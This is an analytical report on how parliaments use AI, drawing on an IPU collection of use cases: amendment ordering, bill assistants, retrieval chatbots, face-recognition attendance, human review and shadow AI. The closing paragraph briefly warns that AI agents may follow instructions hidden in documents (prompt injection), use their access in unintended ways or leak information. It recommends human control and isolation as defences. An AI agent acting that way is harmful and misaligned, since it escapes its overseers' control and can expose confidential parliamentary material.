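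The Italian Chamber of Deputies also uses AI to handle amendments, but for a more specific task (entries 004 and 005). Staff first number amendments in the order in which members submit them. The Chamber then has to vote on them in a different order, because some votes make others unnecessary. If members delete an article, for example, they no longer need to vote on its wording. The Italian system combines fixed patterns with AI to produce the voting order, and staff can drag an amendment to another place. One success metric is the share of amendments that staff move, which is useful as long as they check the whole list.

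A second Italian tool lists the amendments similar to each amendment, scores their similarity and leaves out any below a minimum score. Staff use the lists when they explain why an amendment is inadmissible, and to avoid treating similar amendments differently. Lists can show relationships that clusters lose. If amendment A resembles B, and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common, the lists show which pairs are similar, whereas clustering has to put all three together or separate one of them. The Italian Chamber expects a few false matches and plans for people to check them. Missed matches are the greater danger to equal treatment, because staff never see them.

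Members of Chile's Chamber of Deputies can draft bills on a platform called CAMINAR, which includes several assistants built on language models (entry 048). The platform grew out of the difficulties that Congress faced during the COVID-19 pandemic and the country's political situation. One assistant advises on whether a bill is admissible, meaning whether the chamber may consider it (entry 054). Another proposes which quorum applies, since some kinds of law need more votes than others (entry 051). A third supplies arguments for or against a text (entry 053).

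The assistants use embeddings to search the Chilean Chamber's regulations and laws, but the entries also list the "LLM's own knowledge" as a data source. An answer may combine current law with material from the model's training that may be out of date or from another country. The Chamber could test the answers on admissibility and quorum by running old bills through the assistants and comparing the results with the official decisions. The Chamber proposes to measure accuracy "when correctness can be determined" but reports no results.

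Arguments are harder to test because they have no single right answer, but the Chilean Chamber lists the same three metrics for all four tools: accuracy, speed and legislative coherence. For the argument assistant, it could at least check whether the laws and facts in each argument are real.

An expert can usually spot a bad suggestion from Ulysses, such as an irrelevant bill in the list, but a CAMINAR user has to know the law or look it up to notice that a quorum is wrong.

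### Two ways to answer a plain question

The Italian Senate wants to let people search its open data without learning a query language (entry 042). A user might ask for the 2023 voting results on the health reform bill. A language model identifies the bill, the year and the kind of information wanted, then writes a query in SPARQL, a language for databases that store facts as links, such as a link from a bill to a vote. The database runs the query, and the user gets a table or a summary.

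With this design the figures come from the database, so the model has less opportunity to invent them. However, the model can still write the wrong query. If the query retrieves a vote on an amendment instead of the final vote, the user will get accurate numbers for the wrong vote. The Senate plans for the system to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The system could also state in plain words what it searched for, such as "final vote, health reform bill, 2023".

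Brazil's Federal Senate uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about texts (entry 072). Users of its APPoIAr applications first choose a collection, such as federal laws, and ask a question. For the Senate's example, "What rights does a prisoner have?", the system finds passages with embeddings similar to the question's, including articles of the constitution. The user selects the most useful passages and can add instructions. A model such as GPT-4 then writes the answer.

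Most chatbots select passages automatically, but the Brazilian Senate's system lets users choose which search results it uses. Users can discard an irrelevant article before it affects the answer. This also saves money, because the Senate pays OpenAI according to the amount of text it sends and receives. But users can select only from what the search has found, and someone who doesn't know the law well may not notice that an important exception is missing.

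The two methods suit different questions. A database query can count all of a senator's votes in a year, which a search that returns a few passages cannot do reliably. No single database field answers a question about prisoners' rights, so the system needs to find and explain several texts. Neither Senate gives a figure for how often its system is right.

### What the Chamber has measured

Apolitical's statement about Ulysses that "No efficiency or accuracy gains have been measured or published" is too broad on accuracy. Souza and colleagues published a gain in recall of about seven percentage points, and Cerqueira and colleagues published stance detection scores for several models. But the researchers ran software on stored requests and comments, and did not observe consultants or members using it.

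Apolitical's statement is better supported on efficiency. The OECD credits Ulysses Chat with giving staff faster access to documents and cutting the time they spend on routine work, but it gives no figures. The Chamber's management report counts the drafts its advisers produced, but a high number could reflect more demand or more staff as easily as better tools. The Chamber also reports that in 2025 it published the official record of each plenary sitting within 90 minutes of the end, but crediting AI with that speed would require a comparison with the years before 2023.

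The Chamber could get better evidence on routing from records it probably already has, by comparing how long requests took to reach an expert, and how often one group passed a request to another, before and after it introduced the model. For search, it could give half of the new requests to experts with the tool and half to experts without it, then compare the time they take and the earlier bills they miss.

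## What the examples show about benefits, risks and governance

Parliaments mostly expect AI to save time, reduce workloads, make information easier to access and help staff treat similar cases alike. Nearly every author in the IPU's collection expects at least one of these gains, but none compares the work before and after a parliament started using a tool.

### Expected and measured benefits

Parliaments can easily overstate the time AI saves if they leave out the time staff spend checking its output. The Italian Chamber of Deputies comes closest to planning a proper comparison. For the tool that puts amendments into voting order (004), it would subtract the time the software takes from the time staff would have needed without it. Suppose staff need five hours to order 300 amendments by hand. With the tool, the software takes two minutes, and staff then spend three hours checking and correcting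 the result. If the Chamber counts only the software's time, it will calculate a saving of almost five hours, but the real saving is just under two.

About half of the examples list user satisfaction as a proposed measure. But staff may like a tool that saves no time, for example because it spares them the dullest part of a job. Counts of output are even weaker evidence. Finland's parliament would ask whether its programmers write more code (045), and Bahrain's Shura Council lists a rise in draft laws and amendments among the expected results of its legislative chatbot (064). More bills may just mean more work for the committees that examine them.

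The Brazilian Chamber of Deputies expects its routing model to reduce bias in how members' requests reach its experts (019). But the model learns from past routing decisions. If staff always sent requests on domestic violence to the criminal law group rather than the family law group, the model will probably do the same, and it will appear accurate when checked against old records.

A parliament may not need a baseline to show that access has improved, however. If a broadcast had no subtitles before, readable subtitles improve access immediately. But live subtitles may not be readable. The Riigikogu would accept a word error rate of up to 40% for them (017), or two errors for every five words spoken.

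The examples provide little evidence of results from actual use. Canada's House of Commons listed no success metrics in its use case for draft transcripts (066), and its later account of the project gives no figures for staff time. The accounts from Angola and Chile and the research on Ulysses do not show a before-and-after saving either.

More figures in the collection would not have been enough to establish the tools' benefits. Parliaments were describing their own tools, and an office that wants money for a system has reason to describe it favourably. Participation was voluntary, and a parliament that has abandoned a project has little reason to write it up. Parliaments in three countries wrote roughly three quarters of the entries, so good results there might not carry over to a parliament with fewer programmers or poorer records.

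Parliaments wrote the entries as planning aids, not as evaluations, so the entries cannot be expected to report results. Two extra fields in the form would still make them better planning aids without turning them into case studies. One would give the project's status, so that readers comparing use cases could see which ones have been built. The other would record how long the task takes now.

### Where a person checks the output

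The Guidelines, which are advisory, include human autonomy and oversight as an ethical principle, meaning that AI should support people's decisions and people should be able to supervise and overrule it. Participants at the Hub's Rome meeting in May 2026 proposed a more practical test for AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own. According to the IPU's summary, a parliament should decide who will supervise an agent, how, and at what points in the work before deploying it. These questions are also suitable for simpler tools.

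Most entries on labelling, drafting and transcription pass this test as written, because they name a person who accepts, corrects or discards the output. All twelve Chilean entries list the "need for human validation at all times" as a challenge, but only three include a validation step in the scenario: the tools for invoices (055) and for minutes of chamber and committee sessions (059 and 060). In the other nine, the user simply receives an answer. The assistant for current law (050) does not let users send feedback, so they cannot report mistakes there.

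Whether a tool's output needs checking before use depends on how much harm an error does before someone notices it, and whether anyone can undo it. Some tools can do without this check. Brazil's automatic routing of requests is low-stakes. If a request on labour law goes to the tax experts, they will notice and pass it on, with a delay of a few hours. A bill labelled with the wrong themes on the Brazilian Chamber's website can stay hidden from readers for longer, but staff can correct the labels.

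The Italian Chamber's live subtitles (003) reach viewers without human intervention. An editor could not correct them without adding a delay. Most errors are easy to put right later because the Chamber publishes a reviewed verbatim report. But a deaf viewer cannot hear that a subtitle is wrong, and a clip with a false quotation can spread before the report appears. The Chamber would measure only the subtitles' speed and delay. It should also measure their accuracy, label them as automatic and correct them in the recording.

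The Italian Senate's bill summaries (026) need checking far more. When a citizen, researcher or journalist asks for a summary of a bill, a language model writes one, which appears on the Senate's website. People ask for a summary to avoid reading the bill, so they are unlikely to notice if it omits an exception or gets a date wrong. They also have reason to trust text the Senate publishes. Since the model writes each summary on request, two people may get different accounts of the same bill. The Senate could avoid this by preparing one summary per bill and having staff approve it, as it plans to do for summaries of sittings. Only the answers to follow-up questions would then go unchecked.

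Public chatbots carry a similar risk. The Italian Chamber wants two of its chatbots to link to their sources (008 and 010), but it does not mention links for the one that explains national laws (011), where a wrong answer could lead someone to lose a legal right. If that chatbot cannot answer, the user gets an apology and a prompt to rephrase the question. The European Parliament's support chatbot (015) passes difficult cases to a person, which is a better design for questions of law too.

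Officials disagree about how far to relax human review. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) reports that Mark Egge, a speaker at a meeting of US state legislatures, thinks blanket review is becoming outdated and the amount of review should depend on the stakes. Chile's Chamber of Deputies is stricter. It requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved, and it bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source, however accurate it is.

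Egge's principle fits the routing and subtitle examples well. But someone has to decide what counts as high stakes, and an understaffed office will be tempted to include very little. The Chilean rule leaves less room for discretion and gives officials a reason to do the checks that most of the Chilean use cases leave out. However, the colour does not show how closely the reviewer read the document.

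### Over-reliance and blame

Human review helps only if the reviewer is still looking for errors. The Shura Council warns that tight deadlines may push its editors to finish quickly (065). Finland's parliament worries that developers who place too much trust in a tool that scans code for security flaws may miss the flaws it cannot detect (045). Better software can make the problem worse, because an editor who has found nothing wrong in 40 clips will probably read the next one less carefully.

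A parliament could measure this by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the editors find, though no entry proposes such a test. If they catch 17 out of 20, they probably miss about 15% of similar real errors. Before publication, staff would have to remove any planted errors the editors missed.

Over time, fewer people may also be able to do the checking. Participants in Rome worried that AI is taking over tasks that junior staff used to learn procedure from. Someone who has never put amendments into voting order by hand will find it harder to notice when the software gets the order wrong.

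Chile's Chamber is unusually direct about how people may misuse its tools. It warns that users may leave the whole task to the language model (048, 053 and 054), including the final version of minutes (059 and 060). It also warns that they may blame the tool for what it writes. For example, a member whose bill fails because it states the wrong quorum could blame the assistant.

Four of the Chilean entries also mention a "corporate responsibility exemption". The English is unclear, but this is probably a notice that the answers are for information only and that the Chamber is not liable for them. If the member blames the tool and the Chamber disclaims liability, nobody is responsible. The simplest remedy is to hold whoever signs a document responsible for its contents, even if software helped write it.

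The lists of challenges are an uneven guide to risk. The Italian Senate lists none for a tool that lets people search its website in ordinary language (024), but three for a very similar tool that searches bills and laws (029).

### Confidential material

Canada's House of Commons runs live transcription of closed meetings on its own hardware (067), while the European Parliament's chatbot on security in its buildings and services runs on an outside company's platform (014). The chatbot probably gives only ordinary guidance from the intranet, but staff questions can also reveal sensitive information, for instance if many people suddenly ask about the same threat.

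Confidential material can still leak inside a parliament when AI runs on local hardware. Participants in Rome discussed office assistants that can search a user's files and emails. If an assistant has access to an unpublished committee report, it may include a passage from it in a document meant for a wider audience, unintentionally breaking parliamentary rules. One proposed safeguard is to label sensitive documents and instruct the assistant to ignore them. This fails whenever someone forgets the label, which is most likely with emails and working drafts. Removing access to folders that contain sensitive documents would be safer but would make the assistant less useful.

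### Face recognition in Bahrain and Brazil

Bahrain's Council of Representatives describes a system that uses face recognition to track attendance and calculate the quorum, the number of members who must be present (052). It works as follows:

1. Cameras film the whole chamber during a session.
2. The software recognizes members' faces and matches them to the seating plan.
3. A live map shows who is present, absent or late, along with the quorum count.
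4. The system alerts staff if too few members are present.
5. After the session, staff review the attendance data and correct them.

The system has a manual fallback. If a camera fails or something blocks the view of a seat, it prompts staff to check. Staff also record any member it does not recognize. These checks depend on the software detecting its own failure, so they do not catch cases in which it mistakes one person for another with high confidence.

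Small error rates matter when attendance is close to the quorum. Suppose a chamber needs 21 members and exactly 21 are present. If the software recognizes each of them 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will recognize all 21 only about 81% of the time (0.99^21). The cameras keep filming, so a missed member usually gets another chance to be recognized, and can object if the map shows them as absent. Counting a member who has just left is a worse error, because the chamber may then vote without a quorum, and a review after the session would come too late to prevent it. A clerk should count the members in person before any vote when attendance is close to the quorum.

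The Council also plans to keep the attendance data and report on patterns over time. It lists privacy as a challenge but sets no limit on how long it would keep the data. Constant filming can capture much more than attendance, such as who talks to whom. A button or card reader at each seat would be a far less intrusive way to record attendance, although a member could press a colleague's button.

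Brazil's Federal Senate uses face recognition more narrowly, to confirm a senator's identity in its mobile app (068). A senator registering attendance or voting in a committee can select face recognition and look into the phone's camera. The app lets the senator continue if the software recognizes the face, and otherwise shows the login options again. This is much less intrusive than filming a whole chamber, because the senator starts each scan and can use another method.

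The stakes are still high because senators vote through the app. Facial recognition software typically converts a face into a numerical representation, called an embedding, and compares it with a stored one. Requiring a closer match would make the app reject more genuine senators, while allowing a looser one would make it easier for an impostor to pass. The Senate warns that the underlying models may be biased, which could mean that they reject some groups more often than others.

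The Senate's success metrics would not reveal these errors. It plans to measure satisfaction, the share of logins that use face recognition, and the fall in password resets, and all three could look excellent while the app accepted the wrong people. Photographs and videos of senators are widely available, and the entry mentions no test for whether a live person is in front of the camera, which weakens the Senate's argument that a face is much harder to forge than a password. A senator also cannot change a copied face as they could a stolen password. The Senate should measure false acceptances and false rejections separately, and send the senator a confirmation of each vote through a separate channel.

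### Mapping and ranking use cases

Since the Centre published the collection, parliaments have had more ideas for using AI than they can carry out. In September 2025, speakers from three parliaments explained how they choose among them, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2025).

The German Bundestag has identified up to 180 possible uses of AI. It sorts them into legislative work, support services such as research and archives, and internal administration, and breaks each process down into tasks. For example, work on committee minutes is too broad to assess as a whole because transcribing, summarizing and approving them are separate tasks, and AI may suit only some of them. This breakdown also shows when several departments need the same tool.

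Canada's House of Commons collects requests from members and staff and looks at which AI tools people already bring to work. Staff group similar requests, since many that seem unique turn out to be for the same thing, such as a research tool. They score each use for complexity, priority, timeline, value to the organization and number of users. If an existing tool meets the need, the House deploys it first.

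Austria's parliament is working with other public institutions on a register of AI systems, so that each can see what the others have tried. The parliament started with speech recognition, using existing software such as Whisper, before moving on to harder tasks.

All three parliaments consider security and data protection when they choose tools, but Canada's five scoring criteria don't include the harm a wrong answer could do. A public chatbot on the law would score well for its number of users, although a mistake would also do more damage with a larger audience. Scoring potential harm and how easily staff can reverse an error would make decisions about human review part of the ranking from the start.

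### The maturity framework

The Centre's maturity framework assesses a whole parliament rather than a single tool. The IPU describes it as an aid to diagnosis and planning, not a standard that every parliament must meet. It has six levels and covers governance, technical capability, organizational capability and democratic impact. According to the IPU, an earlier draft that the Hub discussed in The Hague in June 2025 had five levels, from foundation to innovation leadership.

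Assessing each area separately is useful because it reveals imbalances that a list of successful projects would hide, such as good software with no one in charge of the data. When Spain's Senate applied the framework, it found that impressive technical achievements could conceal gaps, according to the IPU's bulletin. The Senate of the Netherlands is using the framework to organize a project with other institutions, the IPU reports. However, a high level is weak evidence that a particular tool works, since a parliament could have excellent policies and a poor transcription system.

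### Shadow AI and the 88% figure

Preliminary data from the *World e-Parliament Report 2026* show that 88% of parliaments report using AI, according to the IPU's account of the Rome meeting. The IPU planned to publish the full report in October 2026. The *World e-Parliament Report 2024* drew on answers from 115 parliaments or chambers in 86 countries. If the 2026 survey had a similar number of responses, 88% would be about 101 parliaments or chambers.

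The figure shows how widespread AI has become, but not how much parliaments use it or how well it works. A chamber with one small trial and a chamber with dozens of tools both count as users. Parliaments with little technology may be less likely to answer, which would make the percentage too high. Officials may also not know what their colleagues use, which would make it too low.

The 23 parliaments represented in Rome described much of this use as informal and undeclared. They saw widespread shadow AI as a sign that the official tools do not meet people's needs, and found that bans rarely work. One institution built a library of approved connections that let staff link their own tools to systems it has tested. Some members buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract or data protection arrangement, and leave the administration to deal with the consequences.

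It is sensible for a parliament to offer staff better tools, but some outside tools will still be unacceptable. A parliament can tolerate staff using a private chatbot to rewrite a public speech and still forbid them to paste in a confidential draft. It also needs a plan in case an approved tool is withdrawn. One provider switched off a model two weeks before the meeting, and the parliament that relied on it had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice.

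According to the participants, a lack of skilled staff holds parliaments back more than a lack of money. Few parliaments have posts dedicated to AI, so most add its governance to existing jobs. The participants found it helpful to name a user, a decision maker, a coordinator, a product owner and an "enabler", who gives front-line staff what they need to use a tool. These need not be new posts, but someone must be responsible for each function. Rey reports that the National Assembly of Mauritius set up its governance framework before it deployed anything, and then built a generative AI portal on its own data. That order avoids having to impose rules on established habits, although one example is not enough to show that it produces better tools.

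Rules matter most for agents because agents can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent may follow instructions hidden in a document, which is called prompt injection. It may also use its access in unintended ways or reveal information it found during a task. The participants recommended human control at critical points, oversight independent of the agent, and isolation from other systems so that one error does not cause others. They also advised parliaments to redesign a process before adding an agent to it. For Ulysses Chat, which is starting to carry out internal processes in Brazil, human control could mean that a staff member confirms every change to a personnel record before the system makes it.
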